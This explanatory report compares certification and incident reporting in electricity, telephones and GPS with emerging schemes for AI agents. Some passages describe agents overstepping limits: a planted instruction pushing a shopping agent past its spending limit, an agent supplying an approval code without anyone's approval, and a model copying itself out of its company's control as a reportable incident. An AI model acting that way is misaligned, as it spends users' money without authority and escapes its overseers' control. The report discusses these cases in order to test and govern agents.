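The payments group is starting from two designs, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. In the version of AP2 that Google announced in 2025, users sign digital documents called mandates. If the user is present for the purchase, the mandate lists the exact items and price, and if the user will be away, it sets conditions in advance, such as a price limit and a deadline. The shop and the payment company can then check the purchase against the mandate.

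A2A also has a permission state, "auth required", which an agent uses when it can't continue without a credential or a person's approval. If the agent is working for another agent, the request can pass up the chain until it reaches someone who can answer it. Ghumare recommends sending credentials by a separate route, because otherwise every agent in the chain could read them. Permission for one step doesn't automatically cover later steps.

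These measures can stop an agent from spending money without authority, and they leave evidence in case of a dispute. But like a spending limit, they don't stop an authorized agent from buying the wrong filter.

### When a valid message carries a wrong action

Common protocols can make agents more dependable by turning some vague failures into precise ones. *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary bank that requires an approval code for transfers above $10,000. One version of the bank's tool states the rule only in its description, while the other includes it in the schema, where software can check it.

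Caldeira had an agent request a $12,500 transfer through each version without the code. The bank's ledger enforced the rule and rejected both requests. The first version returned only "transfer rejected", and the agent stopped. The second named the missing field, so the agent copied the code from the user's instructions and tried again, and the transfer went through.

Caldeira staged this single example, leaving the approval code out of the first attempt because a capable model would often have included it. The demonstration shows how a precise error message can help an agent recover, but not how often agents make such errors. The strict schema also contained the code, so any agent that read the schema could have supplied it without anyone's approval. Caldeira notes that a real bank would have to verify the approval on its own server.

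Even the strict version would accept a transfer to the wrong account if the account number had the right format. Like the travel adapter, the schema ensures that the message fits, but it can't check whether the action suits the user.

Suppose the household-supplies agent gets 25 orders in 1,000 wrong, and 10 of those have a missing or badly formatted field. A strict schema that catches all 10 would reduce the failure rate to 15 in 1,000, or about 1 in 67, which is still above the limit of 1 in 80 at which the user can stop checking. The remaining errors also look the most like correct orders.

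A correct message can do harm if the agent sends it twice. If the connection drops after the shop has charged the card but before its reply arrives, the agent may repeat the order and buy two filters. Software can prevent this by giving each order a unique number and ignoring duplicates. But this protection "is not directly enforced by MCP", according to May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency, quoted in the TinyFish newsletter *The protocol learned to stop and ask*. Each developer therefore has to add it.

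### Infrastructure beyond the protocols

Chan and colleagues argued in 2025 that agents need a wider set of shared systems, which they call agent infrastructure. They compare it to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which make roads safer whoever is driving. Most research on agent safety is more like driver training, because it tries to improve the agent itself.

The proposal covers three functions. The first is attribution, which connects an agent's actions to a person or company, much as a number plate connects a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only when necessary, such as for a court case. If an agent caused harm, attribution would give people someone to pursue, since the agent itself isn't a legal person.

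The second function is shaping how agents interact with others. Besides communication protocols, it includes separate channels for agents' traffic, ways for people to intervene, and mechanisms that hold agents to their agreements. The third is responding to problems by reporting incidents and undoing agents' actions. MCP and A2A mainly provide communication. A2A also lets a client cancel an unfinished task, but reversing a completed booking depends on the repair company.

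Chan and colleagues also point out that these systems differ in how much they depend on others using them. A communication protocol is useful only if both sides adopt it, and an agent's ID only if others recognize it. Tools for intervening and undoing mistakes, such as a delay before an order goes out, can help even if few companies adopt them.

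## Certifying products, installers and operators

Companies can run the conformance tests for MCP and A2A on their own software and report the results. A buyer who doesn't want to rely on the supplier's word needs an independent certifier. Fire insurers were among the first to pay for an independent certifier of electrical goods in the United States.

### Fire insurers and the first electrical code

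Fires soon followed the first electric lights. By 1881 one insurer had reported 23 fires in 65 New England textile mills, according to the chronology *NEC History*. That October, New York's fire insurers published an early wiring standard, which Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999) treats as the ancestor of the modern code. Other groups wrote their own, and by 1895 the country had five conflicting codes.

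The 1893 World's Fair in Chicago was a much larger risk. Miles of new wiring ran close to walls of jute and plaster, and the insurers considered refusing cover, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorized history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL). They brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer who inspected buildings for Boston's fire insurers, and agreed to insure the fair partly because of his inspections. Merrill had already urged his Boston employer, without success, to test electrical equipment before it went on sale. In 1894, with money from insurers and some manufacturers, he opened the laboratory that later became UL, above a Chicago fire station. In 1895 it completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

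The laboratory's first official test was of an asbestos paper that the maker described as fireproof and nonabsorbent. Merrill found that it was fireproof but absorbed moisture, which made it useless as electrical insulation. UL and other fire-prevention experts later helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools, and its dust turned out to be deadly. The fire tests were accurate, but nobody was testing whether the dust was harmful.

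Merrill also helped replace the five codes with one. He represented the National Board of Fire Underwriters at a conference in New York in March 1896 (recorded in Mike Holt Enterprises' *National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules*). According to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor, the organizers sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe. The first National Electrical Code appeared in 1897. The National Fire Protection Association, a private safety organization, took it over in 1911 and still publishes it.

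Insurers could refuse to cover a badly wired building, but they couldn't ban it. According to ESFI, the code becomes law only when a state or local government adopts it, and it is now in use in all 50 states. A legislature or agency usually adopts it through a short rule that names an edition and lists any local changes. A new edition comes out every three years, but governments don't always adopt it right away. Delaware adopted the 2014 edition in March 2016, according to NEMA. The code also gives certification legal force, because it requires approved equipment and local inspectors normally accept a recognized laboratory's mark as evidence that equipment should be approved.

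### From the first sample to the mark

In UL's early system, a manufacturer applied with a description of its product, and UL decided how many samples it needed. Engineers tested the samples in normal conditions, then harsher ones, to find the point where they failed. A council of outside experts, many of them insurers, reviewed the results. In 1916 the process took a month on average, and about half the products passed.

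The manufacturer could then put UL's label on the product. But the label also went on thousands of units that nobody had tested, so from 1906 UL inspected factories as well. An inspector checked the first batch against a handbook written for that product and returned regularly. By 1923 UL was issuing 50 million labels a month. Its inspectors now usually arrive unannounced. If they find the factory has switched to a cheaper part without approval, UL can bar the manufacturer from using the label on those units, and can withdraw the certification if the problem continues.

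Manufacturers have paid for this work since 1917, when UL separated its finances from the insurers'. They pay whether or not the product passes, so UL earns nothing extra by approving a bad one, but it could still lose a customer to a more lenient laboratory. The main safeguard is that insurers and inspectors can stop accepting a mark they no longer trust.

These tests don't measure a failure rate. If all ten samples pass, a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than 26 percent of units would fail the same tests. Engineers are much more confident than that because they understand how heat and moisture damage insulation, the tests are harsher than ordinary use, and the factory makes every unit the same way.

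An AI agent meets the last of these conditions better than a lamp does, because copies of software are identical, but it doesn't meet the others. A cable that survives a high voltage will also survive a lower one, but an agent that completes a hard task may still fail an easy one. In Princeton University's tests, agents often failed tasks they had already shown they could do. A certifier therefore has to run many realistic tests rather than rely on a few difficult ones.

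### Licensing the people who install it

A certified cable can still start a fire if someone connects it badly. Most American states license electricians, and the rest leave licensing to cities and counties. An apprentice typically works under supervision for about four years and then takes an exam, much of it on the electrical code. With more experience and another exam, an electrician can earn a master's licence, which many places require for running a contracting business. The licensing board can suspend or revoke a licence.

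An inspector also checks individual jobs. In a new house, the inspector normally visits once while the wires are still visible and again when the sockets and panel are in place. The utility usually won't connect the supply until the work passes. The householder can ignore the wiring because separate bodies have examined the parts, the electrician and the finished job.

Somebody who connects an AI agent to a company's email and payment systems does similar work. Even a reliable agent can do a lot of damage if it has access to the wrong account, but the person who sets it up generally needs neither a licence nor an inspector's approval.

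### Opening the telephone network

Until 1968, AT&T's tariff, the terms it filed with its regulator, barred customers from attaching equipment that the telephone company hadn't supplied. AT&T argued that it had to control everything connected to the network to keep the network reliable. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold the Carterfone, which let people with two-way radios talk to people on the telephone. The user placed a telephone handset in the Carterfone's cradle, which passed sound between the two systems without an electrical connection.

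In its Carterfone decision, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that the Carterfone did not harm the telephone network. It struck down the telephone companies' ban on other makers' equipment because the ban covered harmless as well as harmful devices, but it left the companies free to propose narrower rules. AT&T then required customers to connect other makers' equipment through a protective device rented from the telephone company.

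The FCC replaced this arrangement with a registration programme, which it adopted in 1975 and extended to ordinary telephones after a court challenge. A manufacturer had its product tested, submitted the results and printed a registration number on each unit. Customers could then plug it straight into the wall. Private bodies have run most of the programme since 2001, and manufacturers can now declare for themselves that a product complies.

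The programme was practical because the FCC defined harm narrowly. Harm meant endangering telephone workers, damaging the network, disrupting billing or degrading service for people who weren't on the call. Testers could check for most of these harms by measuring voltages and signal levels. They didn't have to judge how good a phone sounded, because its owner would soon find out. If a registered device caused harm, the telephone company could temporarily disconnect it.

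Online shops and banks could register agents in a similar way. They could test whether an agent identifies itself, stays within spending limits and avoids flooding a website with requests. This would protect the shops and their other customers, but it would do less for the agent's user, because a wrong order usually produces no sign that anything went wrong.

### GPS receivers for pilots and for everyone else

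Pilots who use GPS to descend through cloud can't check their position by eye. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves their receivers. A manufacturer tests its design against a detailed performance standard, submits the evidence and shows that its factory can produce the design consistently. Unlike most product certifications, this one sets a maximum failure rate. When a satellite fault pushes the position outside the permitted error, the receiver must not fail to warn the pilot in more than 1 case in 1,000. Manufacturers demonstrate this largely by simulating many satellite arrangements on computers.

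The FAA approves the receiver's installation separately from the receiver itself, because a badly placed antenna can lose satellites when the aircraft turns. For some demanding procedures, the airline and its crews need approval too.

Testing alone can't show that the receiver's software is reliable enough, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave in 1993, so the FAA also examines how the manufacturer developed it. Under the usual guidance, DO-178C, the required evidence depends on how much harm a failure could do. For the most critical software, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and people who didn't write the code must verify much of the work. So certifying a process can be useful when nobody can test the product enough, provided the process is closely tied to the failures that matter.

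Nobody certifies the accuracy of the position on a phone's map. Regulators approve the phone's radio emissions, and the FCC requires American mobile companies to locate most emergency callers to within 50 metres, but neither requirement covers the position shown on the map. Phone users can usually manage without certification because they can see the street and a wrong turn does little harm. Many pilots carry a tablet with a GPS map, but they can't use it in place of an approved receiver when they fly on instruments. The receiver uses the same satellites as a phone, but it needs approval because an error could do more harm.

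### What five schemes examine

Five kinds of outside check apply, or will soon apply, to AI agents or the companies behind them, but none sets a maximum failure rate.

| Scheme | What it examines | Failure rate | Who pays | Can approval be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | Not measured | The company | Yes, by the certifier |
| AIUC-1 | A chosen agent and the company's controls | Repeated tests, but no published pass mark | The agent's supplier | AIUC can refuse to renew it |
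| European AI Act standards | High-risk AI systems and their suppliers' procedures | Suppliers declare accuracy, but there is no general minimum | The supplier | Yes, where an outside body certifies; regulators can also act |
| White House Accord auditors | A company's safety controls | None announced | The company | There is no certificate |
| Embedded evaluators | Models and safety work inside Anthropic and OpenAI | No limit set | METR has traditionally taken no payment from AI companies | There is no certificate |

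ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning a company's policies, responsibilities and reviews for its AI work. The company decides which activities to include, assesses the risks, sets its own objectives and chooses controls. A certifier then audits whether the system meets the standard and whether the company follows its own system. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser observes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard addresses this system, not how an agent behaves. A company could hold a certificate while its agent gets 1 order in 20 wrong, as long as the company had assessed that risk and managed it as planned.

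Certifiers must themselves meet detailed rules. A companion standard covers auditors' competence, follow-up audits and the procedures for suspending or withdrawing a certificate, according to iTeh Standards' summary, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). National accreditation bodies check that certifiers comply. India's NABCB, for example, uses its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which requires each certifier to keep authority over decisions to grant, refuse or suspend certificates. A certificate normally lasts three years, with an audit at least once a year.

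Like aviation software certification, ISO/IEC 42001 certification examines the process, but its connection to failures is much looser. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, requires specific evidence that the software does what its requirements state. ISO/IEC 42001 has to suit any organization that develops or uses AI, so it leaves most decisions about evidence to the company.

### A certificate for an individual agent

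AIUC-1 is closer to UL's approach. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched it in 2025. AIUC described the process in its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. An outside auditor examines the supplier's controls, AIUC tests the agent, and AIUC then reviews the results and issues the certificate.

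AIUC uses the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorized refund. The supplier shows that it has restricted the agent to approved tools, capped its transactions and logged its actions. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorized actions, open restricted data or make decisions outside its job. The standard requires outside tests of tool use at least every three months, along with tests for false statements and harmful answers.

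These tests could reveal that a planted instruction lets the household-supplies agent exceed its spending limit. They might not cover ordinary mistakes, such as buying the wrong filter. If the supplier listed wrong orders among its serious risks, outside experts would have to test for them. But the published requirements don't set a limit on wrong orders, so a buyer would need to see the test results as well as the certificate.

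Buyers should also check what the certificate covers. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent and lets the supplier choose which agent to certify, with which tools and data. The supplier also chooses its auditor. BSI, one such auditor, describes its job in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* as assessing governance, policies, processes and operational controls, which leaves AIUC to test the agent. AIUC accredits the auditors itself, whereas independent national bodies accredit the certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001.

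Zeltser's most serious concern is that AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. He compares this to credit-rating agencies, whose customers paid for their own ratings and received inflated ones before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that a bad certificate would cost them money, because they would have to pay claims. UL's early backers had the same reason to be strict. The argument is weaker for agents that AIUC certifies but doesn't insure, and AIUC still has an interest in selling more certificates.

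AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few certifiers or test methods could create "correlated false confidence". If hundreds of companies relied on one set of tests, a gap in those tests could affect all of their agents at once, which would be a common-cause failure. AIUC also tells financial institutions not to treat a supplier's certificate as proof that they have set up the agent safely in their own systems. Electrical regulators likewise distinguish a certified cable from an approved installation.

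### Europe's unfinished standards

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest product rules to uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. These rules would not normally cover an agent that orders water filters. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations, are writing standards to support the rules. Once the European Commission formally accepts a standard, regulators must presume that a supplier who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

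The Commission originally asked for the standards by April 2025. They were so late that in October 2025 the two organizations adopted faster procedures, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The EU has also postponed the rules. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due in August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts, apply from 2 August 2028.

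The planned standards cover both the product and the company, including accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, risk management and quality management. The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate the systems are and how they measured this, though it sets no general minimum. A buyer could use the declared accuracy to decide whether checking is worthwhile.

Suppliers will measure many of these figures themselves, because the Act lets most of them assess their own high-risk systems. Outside bodies will have to assess some biometric systems and many products that already need independent certification. Their certificates can last four or five years, depending on the type of system, but these bodies can suspend or withdraw them earlier. If a system breaks the rules, national regulators can order it off the market, whoever assessed it.

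### Auditors and resident evaluators

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The voluntary agreement covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December, each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

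The auditors will therefore start before the companies have to finish the standards they will be audited against. The companies will also write those standards themselves, so an auditor could confirm that a company meets them without showing that they are strict enough. Stan notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. An auditor who reports problems can embarrass a company, but the agreement doesn't create a certificate that the auditor could revoke.

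Other outside experts already work inside two of these companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The four organizations can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

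Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Both can follow work as it happens and may notice problems that a yearly audit would miss. But bank examiners work for an authority that can fine a bank or restrict its business, whereas METR's staff can't stop either company from releasing a model and depend on agreements with the companies for access. They are also mainly looking for dangerous behaviour in the most advanced models. Their work could reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but it doesn't measure how often an agent makes everyday mistakes, such as ordering the wrong filter for a household.

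### Certifying something that keeps changing

UL needed about a month to test a product in 1916, and the manufacturer could then sell the same design for years. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026. At that pace, about seven new models would appear between AIUC-1's quarterly tests. A supplier can keep a certified agent on an older model for a while, but the provider may eventually withdraw that model, and customers may want a better one before then.

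Aviation regulators deal with this by letting the maker of an approved GPS receiver make minor changes without a new approval, but requiring one for a major change. AIUC recommends a similar approach to financial regulators. Its list of changes that should prompt a reassessment includes a new model or model version, new instructions, new tools, wider permissions and a move into another country. AIUC suggests repeating only the affected tests where the institution can show that the rest of the system hasn't changed. This works well for a new spending limit but helps much less with a new model, because the model influences almost everything the agent does.

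AIUC-1 requires suppliers to decide which changes need formal approval from a named person in the company. Its examples include choosing a different model, removing a safeguard and any change that moves test scores by 10 percent. The 10 percent threshold would be too loose for a reliable agent. If the agent's success rate drops from 99 to 95 percent, its score changes by only about 4 percent, but it fails five times as often.

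When a company applies to the US Food and Drug Administration for approval of a medical device, it can include a plan listing the changes it expects to make to the device's AI software, the tests for each new version and the results required. If the agency accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The European AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. In both cases, the approval covers a procedure for testing new versions as well as the version on sale today.

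This could work for agents with narrow jobs and modest limits. The household-supplies agent needs only about 240 clean orders to show that it meets its limit. At five minutes an order, 20 copies could finish in an hour, so a certifier could test every new version before the supplier switched to it. A limit of 1 in 100,000 requires 300,000 clean runs, which would be much harder to repeat for every version.

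Frequent testing also gives a bad agent more chances to pass by luck. If a supplier submits 14 versions exactly at the limit, each with a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 51 percent. The certifier would have to record failed attempts and demand stronger evidence from a supplier that keeps trying. It would also need new tasks each time, because a supplier that knew the old ones could adjust its agent to pass them.

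## Recording failures in service and changing the rules

A certificate describes how a product performed in tests. To learn how often it fails afterwards, somebody has to record its failures in service and how much people used it. Operators and regulators keep these records for GPS, telephones and electricity, and use them to check whether a system meets its limits and to change rules that didn't work.

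### What the GPS audits found

The US Space Force pays the University of Texas to check each year whether GPS met its performance standard. *An Analysis of Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance for 2024* (Stein, Finn and colleagues, 2025) compares the position and time that each satellite broadcast with more precise values calculated afterwards. It also uses measurements from ground stations. Both methods can produce false alarms, so the researchers examined every apparent failure by hand. Anyone with the right skills and access to an archive of GPS data can repeat the checks.

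All 31 satellites broadcast the original civilian navigation message, and 24 also broadcast a newer one. The original message met every limit the researchers examined. One limit covers integrity failures, which are large errors without a timely alert, and allows one per 100,000 satellite-hours. The original message had one in 270,313 satellite-hours. The newer message had four in 209,271, or about one per 52,000, which exceeded the limit. It also narrowly exceeded a limit on the share of time with such an error, because its four failures lasted 143 minutes in total and the limit allowed about 126.

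| Date in 2024 | Cause | Largest error | Tolerance, newer message | Duration | Also a failure for the original message? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May | Wrong clock correction after a break in the signal | 7.1 m | 3.8–4.1 m | 55.5 min | No |
| 25 May | Sudden change in the satellite's clock | 39.7 m | 10.2 m at the start | 44 min | Yes, for 34.5 min |
| 1 November | Unstable clock | 3.8 m | 2.9–3.0 m | 21 min | No |
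| 3 November | The same unstable clock | 3.7 m | 3.1–3.3 m | 22.5 min | No |

The newer message did worse partly because it can be held to a tighter tolerance. The tolerance depends on the accuracy figure the satellite broadcasts, and for the original message it is never tighter than 10.6 metres. The newer message can broadcast a smaller figure, so errors of less than four metres counted as failures in November. Most drivers would never notice an error that small, but it could mislead a receiver that relies on the broadcast figure to calculate its own margin of error.

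One year is also too short to measure such a low rate precisely. If the newer message's true failure rate were exactly at the limit, it would have a 16 percent chance of four or more failures in that many hours. The original message, at the same rate, would have a 25 percent chance of one or none. These figures assume independent failures, but two of the four came from the same clock within about 30 hours. The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence about whether either message meets the limit in the long run. Earlier audits provide more evidence for the original message. The US government's web page *GPS Performance* reports that GPS met every limit examined in 2013, and a later version reports the same for 2019.

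In 2024, unscheduled interruptions to GPS signals affected a total of five hours across all 24 orbital slots, while the standard allowed 42. The operators announced every scheduled interruption more than 48 hours ahead.

The FAA checks GPS every quarter, using receivers at 28 reference stations. According to its *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance Analysis Report* (2025), GPS met every requirement evaluated from July to September 2025. Satellites went out of service seven times, twice without advance notice, but every station had adequate service throughout. Britain's aviation regulator also receives quarterly reports, such as Copple's *Global Positioning System (GPS) Performance* (2026), which covers April to June 2026. People who never check GPS can therefore rely on several organizations that do, not all of them part of the US government.

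### How telephone outages became public record

Telephone companies didn't have to report outages to the US government until 1992. In September 1991, an AT&T failure cut off most long-distance calls to and from New York City and disrupted its airports. Congress asked how common such failures were, but nobody knew, including the FCC. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) sent questionnaires to 18 large companies and counted 1,006 outages in 1990 and 1991 that affected at least 10,000 customers for at least 15 minutes. GAO's *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993) put the number of customers affected at 69 million.

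The FCC's first reporting rule, adopted in February 1992, covered outages that lasted at least 30 minutes and affected 50,000 or more customers. Companies had to notify the FCC within 90 minutes and send a full report within 30 days. GAO calculated that this threshold would have covered only 121 of the 1,006 earlier outages, but those 121 accounted for more than two-thirds of the affected customers. The FCC later lowered the threshold to 30,000 customers and added outages at airports, nuclear plants and emergency call centres. According to an FCC paper on outage reporting, an industry committee analysed the reports weekly, quarterly and annually.

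Kuhn used these reports to study outages from April 1992 to March 1994. He measured each one in customer-minutes, the number of customers affected times the outage's length. By that measure, a 20-minute outage that affects 10,000 people is almost seven times as bad as a 30-minute outage that affects 1,000. Customer-minutes rank the causes differently than a count of outages would. The 44 percent of downtime that he attributed to overloads came from only 18 of the 303 outages in his main table. Software errors caused 44 outages but only 2 percent of the downtime, because engineers usually fixed them quickly.

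Kuhn points out that customer-minutes exaggerate the effect of overloads, because companies reported everyone the overloaded equipment served, including people whose calls weren't affected. Mistakes by the telephone companies' own employees accounted for nearly two-thirds of the customer-minutes from causes the companies could control.

Kuhn also concluded that the network was available more than 99.999 percent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with his own table. The outages add up to about 17.1 billion customer-minutes over two years. The United States had roughly 150 million telephone lines then, so the average line lost about 57 minutes a year, an availability of about 99.99 percent. Without overloads, the loss is about 32 minutes, still six times what 99.999 percent availability allows. Kuhn doesn't explain his calculation. He may have measured the network as a whole, where the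 failure of one switch barely matters, but the lower figure is more useful to that switch's customers.

Enriquez, Brown and Patterson, in *Lessons from the PSTN for Dependable Computing*, repeated the exercise with 179 reports from 2000. They added a third measure, the number of blocked calls, which are calls that people tried to make and couldn't. An outage at 2 a.m. and one at 2 p.m. can have the same customer-minutes, but the afternoon outage blocks far more calls.

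| Cause, in 2000 | Share of outages | Share of customer-minutes | Share of blocked calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company staff and contractors | 38% | 33% | 40% |
| Other people, mostly by cutting cables | 16% | 30% | 24% |
| Hardware | 30% | 19% | 25% |
| Software | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| Overload | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Human error dominates on all three measures. But overloads caused 44 percent of the customer-minutes in Kuhn's data and only 1 percent in 2000. The network may have gained capacity in between. A few very large events can also change the total substantially, and Enriquez and colleagues left out four reports whose numbers looked inconsistent with the rest. Two years of failure records may therefore not predict what will go wrong later.

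Researchers outside government can no longer repeat these studies in full, because in 2004 the FCC began to treat outage reports as confidential. The Department of Homeland Security feared that the reports would help attackers. That year the FCC also extended reporting to mobile and satellite companies and adopted a common threshold of 900,000 user-minutes, such as 30,000 users for 30 minutes. The FCC's *Incident Report* (2021) noted that companies still didn't have to report internet outages when Verizon's internet service failed in the northeastern states in January 2021.

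### Outages that the operator didn't notice

A company can report only the failures it knows about. Under the FCC's *47 C.F.R. § 4.9*, a cable company must notify the FCC of a large telephone outage within 120 minutes of discovering it. In April 2014, software that routed emergency calls in seven American states reached a built-in limit of 40 million calls and stopped accepting new ones. People who dialled 911 heard a fast busy signal, but the system took over an hour to raise an alarm and then classified the problem as low-level, according to IEEE Spectrum's *FCC Chairman Calls April's Seven State Sunny Day 911 Outage Terrifying*.

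Optus, an Australian telephone company, had a similar failure on 18 September 2025. Ordinary calls still worked, but many calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, did not. An independent review found that Optus didn't know about the problem for 13 hours, according to The Nightly's *Optus taken to Federal Court by ACMA over deadly Triple Zero outage* (2026). About 75 percent of 605 attempted emergency calls failed, and police linked two deaths to the failed calls. Because emergency calls were a tiny share of all calls, Optus's overall availability that day would have looked normal.

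The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) fined Optus and related companies more than A$12 million after an outage in November 2023. In July 2026 it took Optus's mobile business to court, alleging 1,005 breaches of emergency-call rules, each with a maximum penalty of A$250,000 (ACMA, 2026). The total penalty could therefore in theory reach about A$251 million.

The government also changed the rules before the case reached court. ACMA's *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026) reports that the regulator used a new legal power in November 2025 to issue Optus a direction about emergency calls. The Triple Zero Custodian (2026), the official who oversees the emergency-call system, writes that the communications minister ordered new rules in December. These require telephone companies to start keeping public registers of their outages by 30 June 2026. The registers will help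 customers compare companies, but they wouldn't have shortened an outage that Optus hadn't noticed.

Verizon's mobile network in the United States failed for at least ten hours on 14 January 2026, and millions of customers lost service. Verizon blamed a "software issue", according to Bloomberg Law's *Verizon Issues $20 Credits to Customers Affected by Outage* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information* (2026), the FCC asked the public and emergency services how the outage had affected them. A company can estimate in its own report how many people lost service, but not how many of them urgently needed it.

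### Electricity interruptions

The average American electricity customer went without power for about 11 hours in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Power was therefore available about 99.87 percent of the time. Hurricanes and other major events caused about nine of those hours without power. In Germany the average was 11.7 minutes, according to the national regulator, which leaves out natural disasters and interruptions of three minutes or less. Even without major events, the American figure is about ten times the German one. An important reason is that Germany has buried most of its local lines, which protects them from wind and trees.

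These averages provide little information about the large, rare blackouts that start in the high-voltage grid. Regulators have learned about those mainly by investigating each one.

### How the 2003 blackout made standards mandatory

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power. A joint American and Canadian task force traced the start to Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines. At 2:14 p.m. the software that raised alarms in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working without warning. The operators didn't realize this for more than an hour, and assumed from the lack of alarms that nothing was wrong. Meanwhile, three major lines sagged into trees and switched off. Their load moved to other lines, which became overloaded. Shortly after 4 p.m. another major line failed, and within minutes the collapse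 had spread across eight states and Ontario.

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body set up after a large blackout in 1965, had already published standards for managing trees near power lines, monitoring and training, but they were voluntary. The task force found that FirstEnergy had violated several, and NERC had no power to fine it. The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties.

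Congress did this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission chose NERC to write and enforce the standards, subject to the commission's approval, and approved the first 83 in March 2007. They became binding that June, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout. The process took almost four years, even though the standards and the organization already existed.

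The effect of the change is hard to measure because blackouts on that scale were already rare. North America hasn't had another since. But if they happened on average once every 38 years, the interval between 1965 and 2003, the chance of none between June 2007 and the end of 2026 would be about 60 percent even if the new rules had no effect. More frequent events that precede a blackout, such as lines touching trees, would provide better evidence, and the mandatory standard on trees requires utilities to report those.

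### What changed after the Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for a different reason at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, when the voltage rose too high. Power stations can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. When the voltage rises past a safety limit, a power station disconnects to protect its equipment. Any reactive power it was absorbing then stays on the grid, so the voltage rises further and more stations disconnect. Investigators from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, described the blackout as the first of its kind in Europe.

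Spain's rules had contributed. A procedure from 2000 required large conventional power stations to adjust to changes in voltage, but solar and wind plants only had to keep a fixed ratio between reactive and useful power. By 2025 solar and wind often supplied most of Spain's electricity, which meant much of the generation wasn't helping to control voltage. The government's inquiry also found that some conventional stations had absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and that the grid operator had scheduled too few of them that day.

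In June 2025 the energy regulator approved a new procedure under which solar and wind plants can actively control voltage and be paid for it. Officials had been working on this before the blackout, and the blackout gave them a reason to finish. Parliament rejected a broader emergency decree in July, but the government adopted some of its measures in November, including regular checks on whether plants meet their voltage-control duties. The grid operator has also kept more gas-fired stations running, which makes electricity more expensive. ENTSO-E's final report in early 2026 recommended further changes, but ENTSO-E can't impose them on national governments.

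Both inquiries depended on detailed records. Grid equipment logs voltages and switching many times a second, so investigators could work out which line or power station had failed first. They could then connect the failure to a particular rule that was voluntary, outdated or widely ignored.

### What companies must report about AI agents

Laws on reporting AI incidents mostly cover severe harm and the most capable models.

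| Law | What companies report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | National regulators | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
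| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents involving the most capable models | A new office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours |

The reporting duty for high-risk systems will have little effect until the EU's main rules for them apply in December 2027. The duty for general-purpose models already applies to those the Act classes as capable of causing large-scale harm. The voluntary code of practice, which many developers have signed, gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's control.

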